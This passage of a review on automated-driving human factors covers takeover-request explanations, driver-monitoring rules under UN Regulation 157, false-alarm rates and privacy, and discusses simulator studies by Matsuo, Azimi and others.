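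In *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, Kim (2024) likewise found in simulator experiments that telling drivers what the automation was doing raised their trust and acceptance, especially when sounds announced the car's manoeuvres. Trust should match what the car can do, so raising it is an improvement only if drivers had trusted the car too little. The final session in Munich suggests that some drivers trusted the takeover requests too much. Helldin's display lowered trust and still led to faster takeovers.

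Whether a driver can safely leave a hazard to the car depends on whether the car can handle it. In *Do you trust me?*, an experiment from 2023, most drivers with a couple of hours' experience did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a sudden hazard, and they did not need to. The drivers who crashed in Gothenburg also assumed that the car was dealing with the hazard, but it could not detect the obstacle.

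Drivers adjust their trust to some extent. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), people using a simulated Level 3 car trusted it less, watched the road more and took over more often when the drive was riskier. After the automation failed, their trust dropped at once and then recovered completely. Full recovery makes sense if the failure was a rare accident. But if it reveals a lasting limit, such as poor detection of objects behind a swerving car, drivers need to remember it, and a message the next time they approach that limit may be the best reminder.

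How often a car should send such messages depends on the road. At 50 km/h, a car takes 36 seconds to travel 500 metres. If there were a zebra crossing every 500 metres and the car issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before each one, the driver would have to watch the road for a third of the trip and could read for only 24 seconds at a time. On a motorway with four such requests an hour, the driver would have to watch the road for 48 seconds of each hour.

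A continuous display takes up the driver's attention even when nothing is wrong. A display that stays unobtrusive until confidence drops below a threshold, and then makes a sound, avoids most of this distraction, but it is then effectively making a monitoring request. If a carmaker finds that drivers need several such warnings a minute on some kind of road, it would do better to offer only Level 2 there and to tell drivers so before they start reading.

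## An experiment on explaining why the car asks the driver to take over

A driver who looks up after a takeover request may see several possible causes. A word or two during the request could identify the actual one, and a longer explanation afterwards could teach the driver when to expect another request. In *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of message in a driving simulator in Japan.

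### Two limits and thirteen practice drives

The simulated Level 3 car drove at 80 km/h on a two-lane highway. It could not handle curves tighter than a 230-metre radius or fog that cut visibility below 40 metres. Ten seconds before reaching either limit, it asked the driver to take over. At the limit, the automation switched off, whatever the driver had done. Inagaki and Sheridan criticised this "let go" design.

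Matsuo and colleagues distinguish the trigger of a takeover request, such as thick fog, from the reason the system cannot handle that condition. They randomly divided 45 people aged 22 to 28, none of whom had used automated driving, into three groups of 15.

| Group | Spoken request | After the driver switched the automation back on |
|---|---|---|
| Bare request | "Take over!", twice (2 seconds) | Nothing |
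| Trigger | "Thick fog, take over!" or "Sharp curve, take over!", twice (4 seconds) | Nothing |
| Trigger and reason | The same as the trigger group | A ten-second explanation |

The explanation for fog was that the system has difficulty recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility is 40 metres or less. The explanation for curves was similar and included a figure of 230 metres.

Everyone first read a manual that stated both limits, along with others that never came up, such as icy roads and tunnels. They then went through 13 learning drives. The first nine consisted of three scenes, each repeated three times, in which fog and a curve appeared together:

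- a sharp curve in thin fog, where the curve triggered a request;
- a gentle curve in thick fog, where the fog triggered a request;
- a gentle curve in thin fog, which the car could handle by itself.

The other four drives had only fog or only a curve, and two of them led to a request. In total, each driver received four requests because of fog and four because of curves.

In the fourteenth drive, the automation failed silently. The weather was clear and the curve had a radius of 150 metres, as in the tenth drive, but this time the car issued no request. Drivers who had not taken over when the automation switched off had about 1.5 seconds before the car hit the guardrail. Afterwards, everyone rated their workload and answered 13 questions on whether the car could drive itself in the conditions of each learning drive.

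| | Bare request | Trigger | Trigger and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the automation switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Hit the guardrail | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

Workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

### What the drivers had learned

The manual seems to have taught the drivers very little. The correct answer to eight of the 13 questions was "no", so someone who had learned nothing and distrusted the car completely would have scored eight. The median in the group that received requests without an explanation was only one point higher, even though these drivers had read about both limits and experienced eight requests.

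Drivers who heard the trigger answered questions about the car's limits almost as well as those who also heard the reason. In the silent failure, however, most of them did not act when the car reached a limit, and they did hardly better than the group that heard only the request. The wording of the questions may have helped them answer, because it included the same terms, "thick fog" and "sharp curve", they had heard in the requests.

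The explanation also gave drivers a figure, 230 metres, that they could compare with the simulator's road signs, which showed the radius of each curve. A driver who remembered the figure could work out from a sign that the car was about to fail. On a road without such signs, the driver would have to judge the radius by eye, which hardly anyone can do.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence for giving drivers both the trigger and the reason is stronger than the evidence that the reason itself helps. Drivers given both took over significantly earlier than drivers given the bare request (*p* = 0.005), but not significantly earlier than drivers given only the trigger (*p* = 0.070). The difference between one collision and six could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.08 on Fisher's exact test comparing only those two groups). The number of drivers who took over in time, 12 against five, is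 stronger evidence (*p* = 0.025 on the same test, uncorrected for multiple comparisons).

Drivers who scored higher on the questions tended to take over earlier, but the correlation was modest (0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.58). Matsuo and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show that understanding caused the earlier takeovers. They calculated the correlation across all three groups, and one group did best on both measures, so a correlation could have appeared even if the explanations worked in some way other than by improving understanding. For example, hearing about the car's weaknesses eight times may have made people more wary of it. A fourth group that heard ten seconds of general safety advice would have helped test this.

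A more serious limitation for Level 3 is that the drivers had nothing else to do. Those who took over in time must have been watching the road. Someone watching a film would have missed both the curve and the sign, however well they understood the system. The experiment therefore shows how explanations might help a driver who happens to look up, but it can't show that they would protect one who is doing something else, as the car's maker intended.

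The lack of other activities also makes the workload result less reassuring. A ten-second message is no burden to someone sitting idle, but it would interrupt a phone call. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in workload.

All the drivers were young, and the session took about two hours. Matsuo and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which drivers soon forgot what they had learned in advance about a system. Their method is meant to prevent this by repeating the lesson after every takeover, but only a study over several weeks could show whether it does or whether drivers stop listening.

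### Why the reason came later

The explanation took ten seconds to speak, which was all the time drivers had to take over, so Matsuo and colleagues postponed it to avoid slowing the takeover. Drivers in the group that heard it drove manually for about 35 seconds, and the explanation began five seconds after they switched the automation back on. By then, they had just driven through the fog or the curve.

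In an earlier experiment that Matsuo and colleagues describe, Körber and others gave drivers the explanation 14 seconds after the takeover request. Drivers felt they understood the system better, but their trust and acceptance did not change, and the researchers did not test whether their understanding was correct. Fourteen seconds is rather early, since drivers in Merat's study needed up to 40 seconds to regain fully stable control. Waiting until the car is driving itself again seems safer.

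*Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) reports an online study with 225 people that compared eight ways of presenting information with a version that had none. The information improved people's own ratings but not their measured awareness of the situation, so feeling better informed is weak evidence of being better informed.

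Explaining during the takeover can distract the driver. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, had 23 people play a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car approached a construction zone. A beep 15 seconds before the zone signalled them to take over. In one version, a spoken explanation followed the beep, and one participant reported forgetting to take over because the explanation was distracting. The explanation is 35 words long in English translation, which would take at least 12 of the 15 seconds to say.

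Participants liked the same explanation much better when it came 15 seconds before the beep. Thirteen of the 23 ranked this version first, while 16 ranked the beep alone last. Eight complained that the early explanation took too long or contained too much information. On a 20-point scale of time pressure, participants rated the beep alone 6.6 on average, the early explanation 5.4, and an early notice without an explanation 2.5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from the extra time. Wiehr and colleagues focused on what drivers preferred, so their results can't show which version led to the safest takeovers.

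Other evidence suggests that explanations make takeovers steadier but not faster. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 64 drivers of a Level 3 car had either a basic or an explanatory interface. Takeover times did not differ significantly between the interfaces in planned or unplanned takeovers. But with explanations, sideways speed varied 46% less and steering angle 58% less. Trust also rose sharply, unlike in Körber's experiment.

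Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, also observed less swerving after takeovers once drivers received advice meant to improve their situation awareness. But those drivers used the simulator for a week and improved with practice, so the advice may explain only part of the reduction.

### Manuals and lessons

Carmakers have traditionally explained a system's limits in the owner's manual. In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested whether such information helps drivers decide when to take over. They showed 28 people videos of a partially automated car driving through a city and asked them to press a button whenever they thought it could no longer cope. Half had received information about the system's functions and limits. Overall, the information did not appear to help them decide correctly.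 The researchers suggest that drivers may need in-car support suited to the driver and situation. The low scores of Matsuo's group that received only a takeover request also support this suggestion.

The content of driver training also matters. Itoh's *Effects of system information on drivers' behavior* presents a series of Japanese simulator experiments on what people should know before using a Level 3 car. In the first, 100 drivers received anything from a one-line description of the system to a full list of the situations in which they would have to take over. Good information worked best when drivers also had experience of similar situations. Older drivers gained less from experience than younger ones.

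Two later experiments tested how to word the information. Drivers who had read that "you" might have to take over put their hands on the wheel more than a second sooner than drivers who had read that the system might malfunction. Itoh also compared descriptions of functions, such as "the system cannot steer if it cannot see the lane", with descriptions of scenes, such as bad weather. Ordinary drivers found it hard to tell from the descriptions of functions when they would have to take over, so Itoh recommends describing concrete scenes.

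Matsuo's explanations only half met this standard. They described a scene, but then focused on the system's difficulty with lanes and vehicles and left drivers to infer what they should do. "In fog this thick, you will need to drive" would be shorter and make the driver's role explicit.

Itoh's drivers also faced a silent failure, when the car overlooked a traffic cone in its lane. Many did not respond adequately, whichever kind of description they had received. Nobody had told them what sorts of objects the car might miss. Matsuo's drivers, by contrast, knew the car had trouble with sharp curves and had been through the same curve four drives earlier. Teaching drivers about one limit seems to prepare them for that limit but perhaps not for others.

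A driver who has repeatedly heard that the car cannot handle sharp curves, and then watches it enter one, is easier to blame than a driver who has only skimmed a manual. This is also true under the German duty to react to obvious circumstances. But a carmaker should not be able to transfer responsibility for every silent failure by reading out a list of weaknesses to drivers who are allowed to look away.

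### Handovers in other professions

Nurses, pilots and power-plant operators also take over tasks from someone who knows the current state better than they do. Clark and colleagues borrowed their spoken protocols from these fields. In one of them, read-back, the person taking over repeats each checklist item aloud. This confirms that the message has arrived, which an ordinary takeover request does not do.

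Many drivers in Clark's simulator found read-back frustrating or slow, and nobody used it when free to choose how to hand over. Another protocol required the outgoing driver to ask questions, such as what was in the left lane. The incoming driver had to look to answer, which could help rebuild situation awareness. But in the first five seconds after these handovers, the car moved from side to side more than it did after read-back, possibly because drivers were still searching the traffic for answers while they steered.

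Drivers preferred to ask their own questions, but people don't always know what to ask, and some ask nothing. Before trying the protocols, participants limited 85% of their free handovers to an announcement and a confirmation, with no information about the traffic. After trying them, they still did this in 30% of free handovers. A sensible compromise is for the car to state what triggered each request and leave further details for drivers who have time to ask.

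Sester, Vollrath and Cheng (2021), in *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication*, propose a car that acts as a "friendly co-driver" and points out the vehicles and hazards that matter for the next manoeuvre. They have not tested the idea. The car would have to choose the few objects worth mentioning, which is difficult in the complicated traffic where drivers most need help.

### How a car could find the true reason

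A car can easily tell the driver what triggered a takeover request if a fixed rule produces it. The software in Matsuo's simulator compared visibility and curve radius with two thresholds, so each message could be tied to the threshold the car was about to cross. A real car that stores the cause of each request, as UN Regulation 157 requires in broad categories, already has some of the information it needs to explain the request.

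It is harder when the request comes from a forecast that things may go wrong. Tabrez, Luebbers and Hayes (2020), in *Automated Failure-Mode Clustering and Labeling*, propose a method for this case:

1. The car simulates many possible versions of the next stretch of driving, each with slightly different control inputs, and gives every outcome a score. A collision, for example, scores very low.
2. It sorts the outcomes into clusters with similar scores and counts how often each cluster occurs.
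3. If a cluster is both likely enough and bad enough, the car treats it as a probable failure.
4. It searches a list of simple statements, such as "visibility is poor" or "a lorry is on the left", for the shortest combination that describes the situations in that cluster. That combination becomes the explanation.

Suppose the car leaves its lane in 200 of 1,000 simulated drives. Visibility is poor in all 200, but there is a lorry on the left in only some of them, so the car would tell the driver about the poor visibility.

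One weakness is that the method groups situations by how bad they are rather than by what causes them. If fog and a sharp curve lead to equally low scores, they may end up in the same cluster, and the shortest accurate label might be "fog or sharp curve". That is the ambiguity Matsuo and colleagues wanted to remove. Another weakness is that the car can mention only causes that engineers have put on the list.

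Tabrez and colleagues planned simulator studies to compare a general alarm with phrases that name the object, its direction or both. They expected a short phrase naming both to work better than a full sentence, but their paper reports no results.

Wiehr and colleagues outline another approach, in which the car translates sensor data into formal statements and uses logical rules to derive that a situation is critical. Language software then turns the steps of the derivation into a one-sentence explanation. The derivation is easy to check, but it is only as reliable as the sensor data. For their experiment, the researchers wrote the spoken messages themselves instead of building this system.

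Engineers can test any explanation the car gives by removing the supposed cause and running the software again. If the car asks the driver to take over in thin fog before a sharp curve, clearing the fog would change nothing, but straightening the road would make the request disappear, so the curve is the trigger. When thick fog and a sharp curve coincide, removing only one leaves the request in place, so the car should mention both. Matsuo's drivers never encountered this combination.

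### Plausible but false explanations

Matsuo and colleagues took their 230-metre limit from Japanese road-design rules, which set it as the minimum curve radius for a design speed of 80 km/h. They did not measure the radius at which a camera loses sight of the lane. Drivers still learned from the explanation, and would presumably have learned just as readily from a wrong one.

A false explanation could do lasting harm. Suppose a dirty camera causes several takeover requests on wet days, and each time the car's message gives heavy rain as the reason. The driver concludes that the system is reliable in dry weather. On the next dry day the camera is still dirty, and the driver now has a mistaken reason to relax. Without an explanation, the driver would have remained unsure why the car made the requests.

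An explanation can also match the car's data and still be wrong about the road. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Awareness to Intent* that research on explanations usually assumes the car has perceived its surroundings correctly, an assumption that may be false in a silent failure. They tested windscreen displays with 48 drivers of a simulated Level 2 car. The displays marked the objects the car had detected, its planned path, or both. When the car missed a pedestrian, the driver could notice that the pedestrian was unmarked or that the planned path ran through them.

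Marking detected objects improved situation awareness the most, while showing the planned path increased trust the most. Awareness seems more useful than trust when the system fails without warning. But these markings, like the confidence displays other researchers have tried, help only a driver who is looking at them, so they suit Level 2 better than Level 3.

Language models, the software behind chatbots, make it much easier to produce fluent explanations. *X-Blocks* (2026), a study of how people explain driving decisions, notes that researchers have used these models in cars mainly to explain driving scenes and to help the driving software understand language. A model given only the scene will tend to produce the explanation a sensible onlooker would. If the scene shows thin fog before a sharp curve, the model might well give the fog as the reason, since it is more striking than the curve.

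In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model decides whether to explain a manoeuvre to the passenger. It is instructed to do so only when the car acts against the passenger's wishes for a clear safety reason, for example by slowing down after a request to go faster. This should prevent unnecessary explanations. The model bases its decision on the passenger's request, a description of the manoeuvre and a summary of the surroundings. It does not receive the calculation the driving software used to choose the manoeuvre, so it has to infer the safety reason from these inputs.

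Research on language models and takeovers has mostly addressed other questions. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Collision risk prediction and takeover requirements assessment*, use a model to judge whether a takeover is necessary. Cockram and Yu (2025), in *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, had a language model talk to 40 drivers on a test track to counter fatigue from having nothing to do. *How LLM-Awareness and Explanation Format Shape Driver Experience During AV Anomalies* (2025) is more closely related because it examines the format of explanations and whether it matters that drivers know a language model is involved. But the driver's experience is a poor test of whether an explanation is true, because drivers may like a convincing false explanation as much as a true one.

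Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024), in *What Did My Car Say?*, studied how errors in a car's explanations affect people's comfort, reliance, satisfaction and confidence in its driving, and they stress the need for accuracy. Drivers who notice an error can at least discount what the car tells them next. Level 3 drivers are least likely to notice errors about events they missed while reading. Wiehr's scripted message about an erratic car ahead contained a possible example. A car could measure the three lane changes, but the suggestion that the other driver "may be ill or drunk" was a guess, delivered in the same voice.

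A language model would add little to the request itself, because two or three recorded words are enough. It could be more useful afterwards, when a driver asks what happened, if it answers from the stored cause of the request and says when that cause is unknown. The car should also keep a record of the words it used. If the car mentions fog but not a curve, and the driver brakes for the fog and then leaves the road in the curve, the driver has acted on the car's mistake. Without a record of the words, the log would show only a correct request and a prompt takeover.

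## Cars that check whether the driver can take over

Even a well-worded takeover request fails if the driver is asleep or in the back seat. A Level 3 car therefore also needs information from the driver, which UN Regulation 157 and China's new standard both require it to collect. The UN test can establish that someone is awake in the driver's seat, but not how well that person would drive.

### The readiness test in Regulation 157

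Under the United Nations regulation, the car must check that the driver is in the seat, wearing the belt and available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

To judge availability, the car looks for signs of an awake person. The regulation gives these examples:

- use of a control that is reserved for the driver;
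- blinking;
- whether the eyes are closed;
- deliberate movement of the head or body.

The car must have detected at least two signs within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. The manufacturer chooses the signs and may set a shorter period, but must justify both with evidence. If the car does not find two signs, or can no longer monitor two, for example because something is blocking the camera, it must immediately give a distinctive warning. The warning continues until the driver reacts appropriately. If the driver doesn't, the car must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

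Suppose a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h just after showing both signs. The car waits as long as the regulation allows before each warning, then starts its minimal risk manoeuvre as soon as it is allowed to and brakes at 4 m/s².

| Time since the last signs | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | Gives the warning | 1.1 km |
| 45 s | Issues the takeover request | 1.6 km |
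| 55 s | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre | 2.0 km |
| 64 s | Comes to a standstill | 2.1 km |

The system keeps driving throughout the two kilometres that the driver is asleep. The danger is that a severe failure, or a hazard the car cannot detect, arises during that minute. A car that detects closed eyes can react much sooner, because the regulation lets it treat the driver as unavailable at any time.

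The test can detect sleep, a faint or an empty seat, but not daydreaming or drunkenness, because daydreaming or drunk drivers still blink and shift in their seats. A driver absorbed in a novel also passes, as they should, since Level 3 permits reading. But passing is no evidence that the driver knows anything about the traffic.

The car checks attention more strictly when a driver takes hold of the wheel during a takeover request. The driver counts as attentive if they are looking at the road ahead or the mirrors, or if their head is turned mainly towards the driving task. This should stop the car from handing control to someone who grabs the wheel while still reading a phone. The check can't detect whether drivers understand what they see, and some drivers on the Gothenburg test track hit an obstacle they were looking at.

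### From eyelids to a judgement

Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021), in *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, divide driver monitoring into working out the driver's state and deciding what to do about it. A monitor uses a sensor to measure an indicator, then infers the state from it. For example, a camera measures how often the driver blinks, and the monitor infers drowsiness.

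In a typical camera system, software finds the face in each image and locates the eyelids, pupils and other landmarks. It uses their positions to estimate how far the eyes are open, where the driver is looking and how the head is tilted. A closed eye in a single image may just be a blink, so the software combines many images. One common measure is PERCLOS, the share of time that the eyelids cover most of the pupil. If the eyes are nearly closed for 12 seconds of a minute, PERCLOS is 20%. The software then applies a fixed threshold, or a model trained on examples, to such measurements to judge whether the driver is alert or drowsy.

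The car's judgement of the driver's state is less certain than its measurements. A camera may measure an eyelid accurately, but a half-closed eye can be caused by drowsiness, low sun or reading a book in the lap. Head position helps to tell these causes apart, since a reader's head tends to stay still while a drowsy driver's head droops and jerks up again.

Halin and colleagues found that research concentrated on five driver states: drowsiness, mental workload, distraction, emotions and being under the influence of alcohol or drugs. Most of the 56 earlier reviews they examined covered drowsiness, and far fewer covered mental workload. Regulation 157's test for availability covers little beyond extreme drowsiness.

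Many cars without Level 3 use a cheaper method, estimating drowsiness from how the driver steers. European Union rules on drowsiness warnings describe this indirect method, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) records the UN forum's unanimous vote for a regulation that follows them. The method cannot work while a Level 3 system is driving, because the car is doing the steering. The car then has to observe the driver directly, usually with a camera, as BMW did even at Level 2.

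### What the car can do with the result

If the camera shows that the driver is reading, the car can add vibration to its takeover request instead of relying on a light. If the driver is holding a tablet, which delays the average takeover by more than a second, the car can make its request earlier when the event is planned. It can warn a drowsy driver while they are still able to respond, and suggest a place to stop.

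If the driver seems slow to respond, the car can also gain time by slowing down before it detects any hazard. A car whose sensors reach 150 metres ahead has about 4.2 seconds before it reaches a stationary object at 130 km/h, and 6.8 seconds at 80 km/h. But driving at 80 km/h in fast traffic is itself risky, so a single doubtful reading of the driver's eyes would not justify slowing to that speed.

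A sleeping driver is seldom a reason for the car to stop at the first opportunity, because sleep, unlike a failed sensor, does not reduce the car's ability to drive. Regulation 157 sets no latest time for the minimal risk manoeuvre, so a car that is working normally could continue to a hard shoulder or refuge area while it tries to wake the driver, which seems much better than stopping in a live lane.

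### The driver's state and the type of hazard

A monitor that could predict how well a driver will take over would be more useful than one that only detects sleep. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of a driver's mental load with those of the hazard. The 38 drivers (average age 28) sat in a simulated car that drove itself until a spoken message asked them to take control. In some trials the hazard was a pedestrian who had walked into the road and stopped, and in others it was a crashed or stopped vehicle blocking the left lane.

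Each driver met both hazards under three conditions: while doing nothing, while having a conversation, and while doing a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier. A wristband measured heartbeat and sweating, and a forehead pad used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Drivers rated their workload after each takeover.

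The type of hazard affected the driving much more than the tasks did. When they had no other task, drivers took about 15 seconds to deal with the pedestrian, measured from when they first used the controls, and about 6.5 seconds less to deal with the blocked lane. The conversation and the memory task changed the time by less than half a second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Drivers also braked harder on average for the pedestrian.

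The physiological measurements were harder to interpret. Azimi and colleagues expected more of the brief rises in skin conductance that usually accompany arousal during the tasks, but counted fewer in total. The rate per minute did not differ significantly, so the lower totals may partly reflect shorter recordings. Variation in the time between heartbeats did not differ significantly overall either. Drivers rated the trials with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those with no task. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare hazard may be demanding in itself, or that drivers neglected the tasks to watch the road.

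The title *When Context Dominates* fairly describes the driving results, but those results don't show that a car can ignore the driver's state. The main measure began only when the driver touched the controls, so it left out the time needed to notice the request and look up, when distraction is likely to matter most. Both tasks left the driver's eyes and hands free. And however ready drivers are, they may take longer to deal with a pedestrian standing in the road than with a vehicle they can steer around.

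Drivers also always met the pedestrian before the blocked lane, so practice may explain some of the difference. Azimi and colleagues did not report using the body signals to predict how individual takeovers would go. They recommend that cars combine several kinds of sensor, but their results support this only weakly, because the signals often changed in unexpected directions. Their finding about hazards is more practical, since a car that identifies a pedestrian early enough could give the driver more time than it would for a stationary vehicle.

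### Showing drivers what they have missed

A car could also compare where the driver is paying attention with where the danger is. Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Ozone*, tested this in a simulator with a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road. An eye tracker recorded where drivers looked, and a computer model estimated how they divided their attention among other road users. The system compared this with its estimate of the risk each one posed, and drew a red three-dimensional outline around any hazard the driver seemed to have overlooked.

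Ten drivers went through ten emergency takeovers, including sudden braking by the car ahead and vehicles cutting in. With the display, the car's heading varied 22% less and its speed 6% less, and the rate of successful takeovers rose by about 8%. All three differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.014, 0.048 and 0.023).

These figures are promising but uncertain because they come from only ten drivers. Zheng and colleagues give no success rate for either condition, so it is unclear how many more takeovers succeeded. The experiment also did not test a display that outlined every serious hazard without estimating the driver's attention. Such a display might have worked just as well, and it would not need a camera to track the driver's eyes.

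*Visionary Co-Driver* (2025) tested a head-up display that used a language model to draw attention to potential risks, with less encouraging results. Drivers recognised 61% of all risks correctly with it and 60% with a basic display. The researchers excluded five of the 41 drivers they recruited because the eye-tracking glasses malfunctioned. A production car would need a plan for such failures, because if the tracker stops working and no red outline appears, the driver might conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

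### Combining the driver, the road and the car

*DEV* (Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025) proposes a framework in which the car continuously adjusts its level of automation to the risk. It defines three indexes, each from 0 to 1. Driver involvement is the proportion of the driver's mental and physical resources available for driving. Environment complexity is the proportion of those resources a driver would need in the current conditions. Vehicle engagement is the proportion of automation that is available.

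For a road of fixed complexity, they subtract the driver and vehicle indexes from 1 to obtain two deficits, and combine them:

cumulative deficit = driver deficit + vehicle deficit − 1

Suppose the driver's index is 0.6 and the vehicle's is 0.8. The deficits are 0.4 and 0.2, so the cumulative deficit is −0.4, meaning driver and car together have more resources than they need. If the driver becomes drowsy and their index falls to 0.1, the cumulative deficit rises to +0.1. Driver and car then have too few resources, and the car might make a safety stop.

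The framework sensibly treats a driver's tiredness as a bigger problem when the car or the road is also causing difficulty. But the sum assumes that a driver and a car that each score half can together do the whole job of driving, which is true only if they cooperate perfectly. It also gives an odd result for Level 4. Only a Level 5 car can score 1 for vehicle engagement, so a Level 4 car with a sleeping occupant always has a positive deficit, even though it is designed to let the occupant sleep. Fixing the complexity of the road obscures that some roads need less than the full score.

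Halin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the indexes or the resulting risk. They describe a proposal by Herzberger and others that might be easier to use. In a "diagnostic takeover request", the car predicts from the driver's first reaction whether the takeover will be risky. It uses the driver's response to the actual request instead of estimating that response beforehand from the driver's eyelids. But the time budget is already running when the car makes this prediction, so the car must still be able to cope if the takeover looks risky.

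Halin and colleagues think gradual adjustment would help drivers adapt, but it creates a further problem for responsibility because a driver's duties don't change gradually. At any moment, the driver either may read or must watch the road. The car has to make clear which applies, even if the automation moves through several intermediate states.

### How often the alarm would be wrong

As with monitoring requests, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate, because drivers are ready most of the time. Suppose drivers are unready 2% of the time, and a monitor detects 90% of these cases but also raises an alarm in 5% of the cases where the driver is ready. In 10,000 checks, the results would be:

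| | Driver unready | Driver ready |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 490 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are correct. If the car checks once a minute, the average driver gets about four alarms an hour, three of them false. With better-rested drivers who are unready only 0.2% of the time, fewer than 4% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of correct alarms to 79%. The simplest way to reduce it is to require stronger evidence, such as two checks in a row that find the driver unready, but the monitor then misses more unready drivers. If errors were independent, requiring two such checks would make 87% of alarms correct, but the monitor would catch only 81% of unready drivers on any given pair of checks. Errors are rarely independent, however, because sunglasses that confuse the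 camera on one check will probably still confuse it a minute later.

Three false alarms an hour would be irritating if the car only chimed, but dangerous if it stopped on a motorway each time. The warning stage in Regulation 157 helps because it serves as a second test of whether the driver is ready. Suppose 99% of ready drivers respond to the warning within 15 seconds, and 80% of unready drivers do not. Of the 670 alarms, about 149 would then lead to a takeover request, and 97% of those requests would be justified.

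The false alarms would still reach drivers as warnings, and the cry-wolf effect applies to these too. A driver who has dismissed the warning twenty times by nodding at the camera may learn to do it without looking up from a film. The nod shows that the driver is awake, which is all the test requires, but not that they could take over well. The regulation's clauses on availability require evidence that the monitor works but set no maximum for missed cases or false alarms, so manufacturers have to decide how to balance the two.

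### When the car knows that the driver is asleep

Level 3 uses the driver as the fallback because a person can usually respond. Once the monitor detects that the driver is asleep, the car can no longer reasonably rely on that driver, and its maker cannot defend a crash by pointing out that the car asked the driver to take over. The car should drive as though it had no fallback until the driver wakes up.

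A driver who sets off exhausted is to blame for doing so, but that does not excuse the carmaker. Uber filmed its test operators but rarely checked the video. A car that detected that its driver's eyes were closed and did nothing would repeat that failure much faster.

Regulation 157 makes only limited provision for a sleeping driver. Even if it is certain that nobody will respond, the car must normally wait ten seconds after the takeover request. This is reasonable while the system can still drive, because the alarm may wake the driver. A severe failure while the driver is asleep is much more dangerous, so a car that has detected sleep should slow down in case one occurs.

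It would be better to base responsibility on what a reasonably good monitor would have detected. If it depended only on what the car did detect, manufacturers would have a reason to fit poor monitors. A manufacturer also should not be able to use a pass in the availability test to blame a driver for misjudging the traffic, because the test does not measure that. Nor should a drunk driver be able to argue in their defence that the car had accepted them as ready.

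Drivers also need to know what the monitor does. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls for the role of the fallback user to be transparent and consistent across sets of rules. A driver who believes the car will always wake them in time may be more willing to set off tired, so the monitor could contribute to the tiredness it is meant to detect.

### Privacy and unequal accuracy

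The safety case for monitoring is strong. According to the European Union, fatigue is a factor in 10–25% of its road crashes, and a person who isn't driving may fall asleep even more easily. But a camera that films a driver's face on every trip can reveal much more than whether they are awake. The states in the 2021 survey include emotions and intoxication. Azimi's participants also wore their wristbands for a week before the experiment and answered daily questions about sleep and stress. An insurer or employer might well want such a record.

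Regulation 157 requires a log of when an unavailable driver caused a takeover request, but the log need not include images of the driver or the warning that came before the request. A driver could therefore receive nine warnings in an hour and respond to each with a nod, and the log would not have to record any of them. Leaving this information out protects privacy, but after a crash the nine warnings would be good evidence that the driver should have stopped for a rest.

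Under the United Nations text, national and regional law governs access to the data. Where that law requires it, anyone who reads out the log together with the car's crash recorder must get a version without dates, clock times or anything that identifies the vehicle or its user. This version still shows how long before the crash each event occurred. Researchers can use it to study why takeovers fail, but it is not suitable for deciding a claim against a particular person.

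In a dispute, the same record can count against both sides. An entry showing closed eyes for 40 seconds is evidence that the driver was asleep, and also that the car had 40 seconds to act. The driver should therefore have the same access to the record as the manufacturer and the prosecution. It would be sensible for the car to process the images itself, delete them at once, and keep only the monitor's judgements and warnings from the last few minutes before a crash. The deleted images could have helped to show whether a judgement was right, but settling a few disputes does not seem to justify keeping continuous video of every driver.

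Monitors may also work better for some people than for others. In the study by Azimi and colleagues, hair and forehead shape affected the quality of the brain measurements. Cameras have difficulty with glasses, shadows and faces unlike those the software was trained on. Participants in experiments are often young, and their average age in *Visionary Co-Driver* was 22.

An average error rate can hide such differences. In the example above, 5% of checks on ready drivers gave a false alarm. If all of these came from one driver in ten, each of those drivers would get a false alarm at half of their checks, or about one every two minutes. Manufacturers should therefore report error rates for different groups, such as people who wear glasses, as well as the average.

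Some drivers might not be able to use Level 3. Under Regulation 157, the system may start only if the car has confirmed that the driver is available. A driver whose eyes the camera cannot track would have to show this in other ways, such as moving their head and pressing a button at least every 30 seconds. That would satisfy the rule but leave them little chance to read.

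## Cars that ask the driver for help or share the steering

Driver monitoring shows whether the driver could take over from the system. The driver may also have information the car lacks, for example that an object in the road is an empty bag. If the car could use that information, it could get past the bag without handing over the whole driving task.

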